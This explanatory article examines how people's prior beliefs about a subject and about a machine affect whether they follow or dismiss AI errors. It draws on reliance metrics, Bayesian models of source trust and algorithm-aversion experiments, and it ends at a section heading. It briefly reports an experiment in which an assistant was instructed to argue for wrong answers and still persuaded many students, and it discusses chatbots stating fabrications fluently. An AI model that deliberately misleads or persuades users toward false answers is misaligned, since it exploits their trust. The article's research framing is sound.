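# How people's prior beliefs shape whether they trust or dismiss AI errors

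## What counts as trusting or dismissing an AI error?

People respond to AI errors in very different ways. Some act on a wrong answer without noticing the error. Others notice it and then trust the system less, sometimes less than its record justifies. Psychologists and computer scientists studied such responses long before chatbots existed, first with statistical formulas and automated controls. They have often asked how much of the response comes from the error and how much from what the person already believed.

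Suppose three people ask a chatbot how many workers died in a factory fire decades ago. Twelve died, and the official inquiry recorded all twelve, but the chatbot answers forty. A student who has never heard of the fire puts forty in an essay. A journalist who has read the inquiry's report recognises the mistake and stops using the chatbot for anything. A former worker at the factory, who has long suspected the owners of hiding deaths, concludes that forty is the true figure. All three got the same answer, so their different reactions must come from differences between them.

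### Two prior beliefs

A prior belief is what someone thinks before new evidence arrives. A person's prior belief about the subject is what they thought the answer was before the AI gave one. The student had no answer in mind, the journalist thought it was twelve, and the former worker thought it was "more than twelve". A person's prior belief about the machine is what they already thought about the AI's ability, motives or typical mistakes. The journalist may have thought chatbots were careless, and the former worker may have thought that a machine, unlike an inquiry, had no reason to protect the owners.

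An experiment that records people's answers only after they see the AI's cannot separate those who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to studies that count how often people agree with an AI. Researchers can distinguish the two groups by asking people for their own answers before showing them the AI's.

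Researchers also need to measure people's beliefs about AI, preferably well before the task, so that the questions don't put people on their guard. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed people's attitudes to AI and automation, waited a week, and then invited the same people to do a seemingly unrelated job, checking AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Among the 2,784 participants, those attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic, and people sceptical of AI caught wrong suggestions more reliably.

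Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found something rather different for forecasts of world events. Their participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much they changed their forecasts after seeing the advice. That depended mainly on how the advice compared with their own first forecast, including how far apart the two were. The two studies' findings may well be compatible, because Himmelstein and Budescu's participants made their own forecasts before seeing any advice, whereas the people checking emissions data started from the AI's suggestion and had no answer of their own to defend. Seeing this possibility requires measuring people's beliefs about both the source of the advice and the answer itself.

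### Four cases

Reliance means acting on an AI's output. Whether it is a good idea depends on whether the output is right, which gives four cases.

| | The user follows the AI | The user rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The student's essay is a case of over-reliance. The journalist was right to reject forty, but by giving up the chatbot altogether will also miss correct answers, and each of those is a case of under-reliance. The journalist took an error as proof of failure, which means treating one wrong output as showing that the whole system is unreliable. The table classifies conduct and not reasons, so the former worker falls in the same cell as the student, though for a very different reason. The former worker took an error for a hidden truth, which means treating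 a wrong output as a sign that the machine knows something others miss or conceal.

The table also leaves out what the user thought at the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of scoring reliance. Ten experiments looked only at the AI's advice and the user's final answer, as the table does. Another ten used a stricter method, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. It gives two rates: how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the person and the AI agree from the start, it is impossible to tell reliance from independent judgement.

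*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Because the AI was usually right, people rejected good advice in roughly 14 of every 100 decisions and gave up a correct answer for bad advice in fewer than three, so under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. But these people could fall back on their own judgement, unlike the student with the essay.

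The stricter method misses the former worker, who thought the toll was higher than twelve before seeing the chatbot's answer. An error that agrees with what a person already believes might not change their answer, but it may make them much more confident in it. To detect this, an experimenter has to record both answers and confidence before and after people see the error.

### Measuring how far people move

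For questions with a numerical answer, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 150 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of a possible 50, giving the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure in an experiment where people guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. For comparison, they note that a person who gets advice from one other person, picked at random, should generally average the two guesses, a weight of 0.5, but that people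 in past studies moved only 30–35% of the way towards the advice.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A person who guesses 149, sees 150 and then lowers the guess to 147 scores −2. Logg and colleagues dealt with this by resetting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy. In the first example, it is 0.4 whether the true figure is 100, which would make the move to 120 over-reliance, or 150, which would make it under-reliance.

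For yes-or-no questions, researchers instead measure how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. Neither measure suits a long conversation with a chatbot, where the user may accept one argument, reject another and never receive a single recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing what users wrote before and after the conversation, sentence by sentence if necessary, and tracking how their position changes from turn to turn.

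### Why other measures give other answers

Many studies ask people about trust, usually with a questionnaire, and do not observe reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for separating trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

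Other studies have people choose between a human and an AI as their source of advice, or have them delegate a decision before they know what the machine will decide. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used delegation with money at stake. Participants forecast how well ten business-school students had done, with a dollar for each close forecast that counted. They decided beforehand whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count for all ten.

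Choice and delegation are all-or-nothing measures, and that alone can make their results differ from the weight of advice. A person who always gives an algorithm a weight of 0.4 trusts her own estimate slightly more, so she may pick her own every time she has to choose between the two. She would then count as rejecting the algorithm under the choice measure, even though she gives its advice more weight than most people give one another's.

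Some forecasting studies seem to have reached opposite conclusions because they measured preferences differently. Some found that telling forecasters how events turned out made them favour human judgement over algorithms. Others, which asked people to continue a series of past figures, found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the first group of studies measured choice and the second measured advice-taking. When they also measured choice in the second kind of task, the contradiction disappeared.

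People's stated trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task, and they cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Convenience can also matter. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed graduate students who constantly used AI despite distrusting it, and who avoided the teaching assistants they trusted for fear of looking foolish. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The study included eight interviews, so it can illustrate this pattern but cannot show how common it is.

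Jones, Wong and colleagues found the same gap in a controlled experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In it, 123 undergraduates answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant that ran on GPT-4.5, a model since retired. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after every conversation. At the end, these students rated their likelihood of following this advisor in real life at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet on the fifth question, where the assistant always opposed the student's first answer, it had persuaded 61% of them to change their answer.

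Students' prior beliefs about the subject explain part of this. The experimenters chose a fifth question that each student was very unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. On the fourth question, where students had been confident, only 35% of those who disagreed with the same assistant switched to its answer. Students also rated honest error and deliberate instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations of the assistant's record, although the experimenters had instructed it to mislead.

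### The main terms

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues compare a driver who shrugs off choosing a bad detour with one who stops trusting a GPS for suggesting the same detour. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm. The study that named aversion measured which option people chose, while the study that named appreciation measured how much weight they gave to advice, and one person can show both. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the work on aversion as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when it is about how people react after watching one fail.

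Automation bias is deferring to an automated system despite contrary evidence, or failing to notice what the system missed. A student who had the inquiry's report open on the desk and still wrote forty would be an example. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. The former worker is doing this if he would have dismissed an answer of eight as a machine's error. But a person with good grounds for suspecting a cover-up might take forty seriously without wishful thinking, which is consistent with the formal theory of learning from doubtful sources.

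Calibrated trust matches how often a system is right on the kind of task at hand. A chatbot that is nearly always right about dates but often wrong about casualty figures deserves more trust on dates.

That kind of trust is hard to acquire with language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their wording gives little sign of whether a claim is true. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these models present fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. A claim that forty workers died in a fire reads as well as a claim that twelve did, and only someone who knows about the fire or checks can tell which is true. When Jones and colleagues stopped telling participants the right answers, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%, so the conversations had given people no usable sign of which assistant to believe. However,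 those assistants had been instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot.

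## Why can the same error raise one person's trust and lower another's?

A person who can't check a chatbot's answer can still judge whether it is plausible. If it seems implausible, either the person was wrong about the world or the chatbot is unreliable, and the person has to decide how likely each explanation is. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives a way to do this. Under this rule, people who reason equally well can reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot after the same error.

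### Judging a source by what it reports

The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) applied this reasoning to newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation*. An inaccurate newspaper contradicts the truth more often than an accurate one does. So when a paper contradicts something a reader feels sure is true, she has some reason to think the paper inaccurate. Their example is a newspaper report that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thought this very unlikely will reasonably infer that the paper has poor information or judgement, even if she is neither vain nor closed-minded.

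Surveys of news audiences fit this account. In one that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives but less than 15% of liberals believed all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% for conservatives and over 35% for liberals. These figures can't show why people trust the outlets they do, but the pattern would appear even if everyone cared only about accuracy.

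### A model with two unknowns

The same reasoning works for a chatbot. Suppose it asserts that more than twelve workers died in the factory fire, which is false. Three numbers describe what a person thought beforehand:

- p is the probability that the claim is true.
- r is the probability that the chatbot is reliable on such questions.
- a is how often a reliable chatbot is right, which is more than half the time.

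An unreliable chatbot answers at random, so it asserts the claim half the time whether or not the claim is true. This model is a variant of one by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in which a reliable source never makes mistakes. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) later compared Bovens and Hartmann's model with how people respond to claims.

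A reliable chatbot can assert the claim because the claim is true and the chatbot is right, which has probability ap, or because the claim is false and the chatbot is wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − p). The probability that the chatbot is reliable and asserts the claim is therefore r[ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)]. The probability that it is unreliable and asserts the claim is (1 − r)/2. Bayes' rule divides the probability for a reliable chatbot by the sum of the two:

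probability that the chatbot is reliable = r[ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] / (r[ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] + (1 − r)/2)

The matching formula for the claim has the same denominator. Its numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the chatbot asserts it:

probability that the claim is true = p[ra + (1 − r)/2] / (r[ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] + (1 − r)/2)

Trust here means the probability a person assigns to the chatbot being reliable. It rises if the person already thought the chatbot's answer was more likely true than false, and falls if they thought it was more likely false. A person who thought both equally likely learns nothing about the chatbot's reliability from its answer.

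Whether the chatbot changes someone's mind depends on how often they expect it to be right overall, which is ra + (1 − r)/2. Someone who is 90% sure a claim is false will come to think it probably true only if they expect the chatbot to be right more than 90% of the time.

### One false claim, four reactions

We can give the former worker, the student and the journalist the same opinion of the chatbot, with r = 0.7 and a = 0.9, so that they differ only in what they think about the fire. The journalist's editor shares the journalist's view of the fire but thinks the chatbot is almost never wrong.

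| | p | r | a | Trust afterwards | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former worker | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Journalist | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Editor | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

For the former worker, the term in square brackets is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and multiplying it by 0.7 gives 0.574. The possibility that the chatbot is unreliable adds 0.15 to the denominator, so trust rises to 0.574 / 0.724, or 0.79. For the journalist, the term in brackets is only 0.18, so trust falls to 0.126 / 0.276, or 0.46.

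The former worker and the journalist agreed about the chatbot before the conversation about the fire, but now they disagree. Their beliefs about the fire have moved in the same direction and are slightly closer together than at the start. If the chatbot's next claim is about something neither has an opinion on, the former worker will believe it with probability 0.82 and the journalist with probability 0.68. Before the conversation, both would have believed it with probability 0.78.

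The editor's trust hardly changes, and the editor mistakes the false claim for a discovery. This happens only if the editor is very confident both that the chatbot is reliable and that reliable chatbots are almost always right. If the editor thought that even reliable chatbots were wrong one time in ten, belief in the claim would rise only to 0.49. The editor's mistake was to overestimate the chatbot before it answered. The inference from that estimate was sound, because a chatbot that is right 98.5% of the time is usually right when it contradicts someone who is right 90% of the time.

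### What happens when the truth comes out

Suppose all four learn for certain that only twelve people died. The former worker, the student and the journalist will all put the probability that the chatbot is reliable at 0.32, because their earlier beliefs about the fire no longer matter once they know the truth, and p drops out of the formula. The editor's trust falls only to 0.66, because the editor began with a higher opinion of the chatbot. If the claim had turned out to be true, the first three would also have agreed, at 0.81.

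People's beliefs about a subject affect their trust in a source mainly when they can't find out who was right. Gentzkow and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion about newspapers. To seem accurate, newspapers in their model slant reports towards what readers already believe, but they do so less when readers are likely to learn the truth later. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy.

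But people have to agree on what would settle the question. The journalist thinks the inquiry's report does, while the former worker thinks it is part of the cover-up.

### A chatbot that might be censored

The former worker may apply the same suspicion to the chatbot and think that it is competent but that its maker censors it. Suppose a censored chatbot answers as well as a reliable one until its maker notices, and then always gives the official figure, true or not. The former worker sees only a 10% chance that the chatbot is censored, a 60% chance that it is an ordinary reliable one, and a 30% chance that it answers at random.

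The chatbot says that more than twelve people died. Asked again a week later, it corrects itself and says only twelve did, and the week after that it repeats the correction. In the table, a reliable chatbot is assumed to have a 90% chance of being right each time, independently of its earlier answers.

| | At the start | After the claim | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
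| Belief in the claim, if censorship is impossible | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Belief in the claim, if censorship is possible | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Belief that the chatbot is censored | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

If the former worker ruled out censorship, the first correction would exactly cancel the effect of the original claim, and a second would take their belief below where it started. But the former worker thinks the chatbot may be censored, and a censored chatbot would have issued the corrections anyway. The corrections therefore barely change what the former worker thinks about the fire and mostly serve as evidence of censorship. After a third correction, belief in the claim starts to rise again, because censorship is now the most likely explanation for the whole series of answers and the first answer seems to be the only honest one.

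A suspicion of only 10% was enough to produce this result, and the former worker followed Bayes' rule throughout. The suspicion isn't absurd, since companies do restrict what their chatbots say. But a person who holds it can learn almost nothing from the chatbot's corrections and needs another way to check, such as burial records.

### Is this reasoning or bias?

Many psychologists would give a less flattering account of the former worker. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 undergraduates two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Some supported capital punishment and others opposed it, and each student read one study that seemed to confirm their view and one that seemed to contradict it. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing, and they were further apart after reading the studies than before.

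Lord and colleagues thought that people accept evidence they agree with at face value and criticize evidence that they disagree with. Edwards (1996) notes that other psychologists had proposed the same idea, including Ziva Kunda in 1990, whose work on motivated reasoning became a standard reference. If this is right, the former worker looks for flaws in the chatbot's answer only when it clears the owners.

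Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that the students' ratings of the studies fit a Bayesian account equally well. A student who is confident that the death penalty deters crime has reason to distrust a study that finds otherwise, just as the journalist has reason to distrust the chatbot.

This reply explains the ratings but not why the students' views moved further apart. In the simple model above, two equally credible and independent studies with opposite results cancel out, so readers on both sides should end up where they started. A Bayesian explanation of the growing disagreement has to add something to that model.

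In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) propose that people may differ in their assumptions about how the evidence came about. Suppose the chatbot flatly denies that more than twelve people died. The journalist treats this as ordinary evidence against the claim, and their belief in it falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The former worker thinks a flat denial is 95% likely if there was a cover-up but only 60% likely if there wasn't, since without one the chatbot might say it was unsure. Their belief rises from 0.90 to 0.93. The two become more certain of opposite conclusions, though both follow Bayes' rule.

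The same three researchers had reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009) that this happened fairly often in simulations of the models they considered. Rational polarization is therefore possible, but the simulations don't establish that the students in 1979 held assumptions that would produce it. Polarization may also be less common than the fame of the 1979 experiment suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence was "a real but infrequent outcome". It distinguished moderates who became more extreme from people who started neutral and formed a moderate opinion.

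### How a small bias can become a large one

The two accounts can also both be true. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) models people who learn rationally which sources to trust but start from slightly biased reasoning. They follow many news stories and never learn the truth about any of them, so they can only judge each source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest several origins for the bias, including motivated reasoning.

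In the simplest version of the model, a person's trust in a source eventually settles at:

trust = source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) / accuracy of the person's own reasoning

Accuracy here is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with one political side. Suppose a person's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Their trust in a source on the same side, with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, is 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.2, or 0.75. Their trust in an equally accurate source with the opposite bias is 0.25. Their trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 is 0.7, so they prefer the less accurate source that shares their bias. If their own reasoning had an accuracy of 0.8, their trust in the two biased sources would be about 0.56 and 0.44, and they would clearly prefer the neutral one.

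The bias grows because people who know they are poor judges expect even an excellent source to agree with them only slightly more often than chance. A little extra agreement from a shared bias then makes a source look very accurate. Such people may also come to see neutral sources as biased against them, or to overestimate their own reasoning. Following sources from both sides doesn't necessarily help, and in some versions of the model it increases disagreement.

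Gentzkow and colleagues' model is theoretical and deals with politics and news. But someone who uses a chatbot for subjects they know little about and judges it by whether its answers sound right is in much the same position as the people in the model.

### What could tell the accounts apart

How far a person's belief moves after one answer tells researchers almost nothing about whether that person followed Bayes' rule. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that nearly any change of belief is consistent with the rule if researchers don't know how informative the person takes the answer to be. The exception is a person who was completely certain beforehand, since Bayes' rule never moves a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

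Researchers could therefore ask people in advance how likely the AI would be to give each answer if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Those estimates and the person's starting belief determine how confident the person should be after each answer, according to Bayes' rule. If the former worker gives the figures above before seeing the chatbot's denial, becoming more confident afterwards is consistent with that rule. If the worker thinks of censorship only after an unwelcome answer, motivated reasoning is the better explanation. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, takes a related approach by fitting Bayesian models to experimental data to identify what makes people polarize.

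Another test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. In the example without censorship, the former worker expects the chatbot to agree with probability 0.72 and disagree with probability 0.28. Agreement would raise belief in the claim to 0.97, and disagreement would lower it to 0.72. The weighted average of those two beliefs is 0.90, the former worker's starting belief. If people's beliefs predictably become more extreme whichever answer they get, they are not following the standard rule.

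In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) stresses that this holds whatever people's background beliefs and whomever they trust. Explanations like Jern and colleagues' can thus account for polarization that surprises people, but not for polarization they could have foreseen. Dorst concludes that the standard Bayesian assumptions are too strict, and that even predictable polarization can be rational.

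The most direct test to distinguish Bayesian from motivated reasoning would separate what people expect from what they want. A patient may expect bad news from a scan and dread it. If an AI reports that the scan is clear, a Bayesian patient will trust the AI less because it contradicted their expectation, while a patient engaged in motivated reasoning will trust it more. Studies of political opinion usually can't separate expectations from wishes, because most people both believe and like their own side's claims.

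### How people update

Collins and colleagues tested whether people judge sources by what they say. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of sources such as a nurse or a drug addict on a scale from 0 to 10, then read a claim by each source and rated the source again. Some read expected claims, such as that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.5 points, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims had the same effect, but unexpected claims lowered the ratings by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

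The effect also carried over to new topics. In another experiment with 416 people, some read an expected claim from a source and others read an unexpected one. Without being asked about the source's reliability, they then rated a second, unrelated claim by the same source, such as that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. People found this claim 0.6 points more convincing if the earlier one had been expected. The former worker and the journalist would likewise differ in how convincing they found the chatbot's next answer, even on an unrelated topic.

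People departed from the simple model in one respect. The model assumes that an unreliable source answers at random, so its claims should not change what people believe. Collins and colleagues found that people believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. Participants seem to have treated such sources as likely to be wrong, which a rival model by the philosophers Olsson and Angere allows for. They may also have inferred a motive, at least when a drug addict recommended valium.

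These sources were all human, but that may not matter much. In an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people received the same advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Kovach and colleagues replotted the data and found that beliefs changed similarly under both labels.

In their own experiment, Kovach and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI whose accuracy they don't know. ("DGP" in the paper's title means data-generating process, here the process that produces the AI's answers.) They showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus, but they never learned anyone's real age during the task.

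The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were right 62% of the time and their final answers 66%, so most would have done better by following the AI every time. Yet in 79% of cases they didn't change their answer.

When participants did change their answers, they moved furthest if the AI contradicted something they had been nearly sure of. Those who put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, and then saw the AI answer "More likely Over 21", raised their estimates from 2.5% to 32% on average. Bayes' rule, applied with the AI's true error rates, would have raised them to only about 7%. Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI moved about 8 percentage points, when Bayes' rule would have moved them about 24. These comparisons assume that the AI and the participants made mistakes independently. That would not hold if, for instance, a face that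 looked old for its age misled both.

When the AI agreed with participants who were already at least 90% sure, their answers moved by less than one percentage point. The pattern was much the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, against 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. People seemed to take "More likely Over 21" to mean that the probability was at least 50%. Those whose estimate was already that high kept it, and the others moved part of the way towards 50%. About a third of individual participants, however, fitted the Bayesian rule better than a more flexible version of the simple one.

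People who chose 2.5% after a few seconds' thought may not have been that sure. But the simple rule still did better when the researchers allowed for participants who had claimed complete certainty without feeling it.

Also, participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, while those more confident in their own first answers gave it less. The researchers told about half the participants how often the AI was right, overall and for each age group, but this made little difference. At the end, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the other group at 67%, and both groups had revised their answers in much the same way.

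There was little sign that an apparent mistake by the AI made people trust it less. On 3,122 occasions, the AI contradicted a participant who was at least 90% sure, and the participant barely changed their answer, presumably because they had decided the AI was wrong. Participants then revised their answer to the next face only 11% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. However, most of these cases came from people who seldom revised their answers anyway. After allowing for this, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Nobody ever confirmed to participants that the AI had made a mistake, so they had only their own judgement to go by.

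## Do people turn away from a machine after seeing it make a mistake?

The people who judged ages from photographs never found out which of the AI's answers were wrong. In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, many participants watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the true result after each one. They were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen how it performed. Later experiments have not always found that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same mistake, and people often prefer an algorithm to a human when they haven't yet seen the algorithm fail.

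### The forecasting experiments

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read application details for real past students, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer and later promotions. The experimenters also introduced a statistical model that used the same details, and described it as sophisticated and built by "thoughtful analysts".

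Three of the four groups then had a practice round with 15 students. One group made forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts and how far off those were, and a third did both. The fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more students, earning a dollar for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

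*An example data analysis*, an online tutorial that reproduces the study from its original data, reports how many people in each group chose the model. The last two columns below show how often participants thought each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles.

| Seen in practice | Chose the model | Expected success of the model | Expected success of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 47% | 37% |
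| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 37% | 32% |

Nearly two thirds of people chose the model if they hadn't seen its forecasts, but only about a quarter did if they had. Seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference to their choice.

The model outperformed the participants in every group. In the practice round, it missed by 23 percentiles on average, while the people who forecast alongside it missed by 27. In the paid round, its forecasts were worth $1.78 and the participants' own were worth $1.38. But those amounts imply that the model came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for participants. Someone who watched it make forecasts for 15 students would typically have seen it miss that target about 12 times.

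The other studies varied the task. In one, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it. But they were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than people in the first study had been to choose it over themselves.

In two more studies, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task where the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. The effect appeared again, but judging by the published test statistics, the link between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model was less than half as strong as in the first study. The larger study, with 1,036 people, directly repeated the smaller one. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it to rule out chance, because some similar, earlier studies had given weaker results.

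### Why seeing the model win did not save it

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who had seen none of its forecasts, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

The estimates in the table explain part of this. People first expected the model to come close 47% of the time, which was far too high. Watching it forecast corrected much of that error. But those who saw only the model's forecasts learned nothing about their own, which they also overrated. They ended up thinking they were slightly more likely than the model to come close, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves.

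That explanation fails for the people who saw both. They still thought the model was slightly more likely than they were to make a close forecast, yet three quarters of them chose their own forecasts. Participants gave these estimates after they had chosen and made the paid forecasts, so the estimates may not match what they thought when they chose.

In confidence ratings, people who had seen neither set of forecasts, or only their own, were more confident in the model than in themselves. Those who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in both. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human. This suggests that people need to be clearly more confident in a model than in the human before they will choose it, and that watching it err was enough to remove that difference.

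Dietvorst and colleagues most emphasize how quickly people lose confidence in a model. In all four studies that tested this, people became less confident in the model after seeing it perform, but only one study found the same effect for the human, even though the human made larger mistakes.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and are shocked when they aren't. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) trace this explanation to a distinction Einhorn drew in 1986. Some people see the world as deterministic, so that a good enough method would never be wrong, while others accept that any forecaster will sometimes err. If people take the first view of algorithms, a single error contradicts what they believed about the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues argued in 2002 that such an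 error is memorable and leads people to use the machine less.

Dzindolet and colleagues reported experiments in 2003 that fit this account. Students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

The airline studies give the idea mixed support. In the larger one, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but got 2. So they greatly overestimated both the model and themselves, though they did not expect the model to be perfect.

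People who watched the model halved their estimate of its exact hits, from 30 to 15, and those who watched their own performance cut their estimate for themselves by about half, from 17 to 8. On this measure, seeing errors lowered people's expectations of the model and of themselves in about the same proportion. The estimate for the model fell by a larger amount because it started higher.

In the smaller airline study, people who had seen the model perform also showed little sign of surprise. They rated it as doing about as well as they had expected, though they may have misremembered what they expected.

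People may also forgive a human's mistake because they think the human will learn from it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms that err because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Participants in the forecasting studies also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a person more readily than a machine for the same error, because the machine seems more likely to repeat it.

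### Betting on a brilliant guess

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed that people don't object to algorithms as such. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, which describes their research, people will accept a higher risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one, and human forecasts offer that trade because they vary more in quality than algorithms' forecasts do.

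Suppose an algorithm always misses by 20 points, while a person misses by 2 points a quarter of the time and by 30 the rest, for an average of 23. The algorithm is more accurate on average. But someone who cares a lot about being nearly right, and sees little difference between missing by 20 and missing by 30, will prefer the person.

On this account, watching an algorithm puts people off because they learn that it rarely gets very close to the right answer. It should put them off less in a predictable task, where the algorithm often does get close. The results of the two forecasting tasks fit this explanation. Seeing the model perform put people off less when it forecast airline rankings, where its forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the true rankings, than when it made forecasts about business-school students, where the correlation was 0.53.

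Other results from 2015 are harder to explain this way. In every group of the larger airline study, people thought the model was more likely than they were to rank a state exactly right. Among those who expected the model to get more ranks exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. People who wanted the best chance of a perfect answer should have chosen the model even after seeing it perform.

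Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also paid some business-school forecasters according to their average error, which gives no special reward for a brilliant guess. These people still tended to bet on themselves after seeing both sets of forecasts. They may have wanted the chance to make a brilliant guess anyway, but they would have been giving up money for it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

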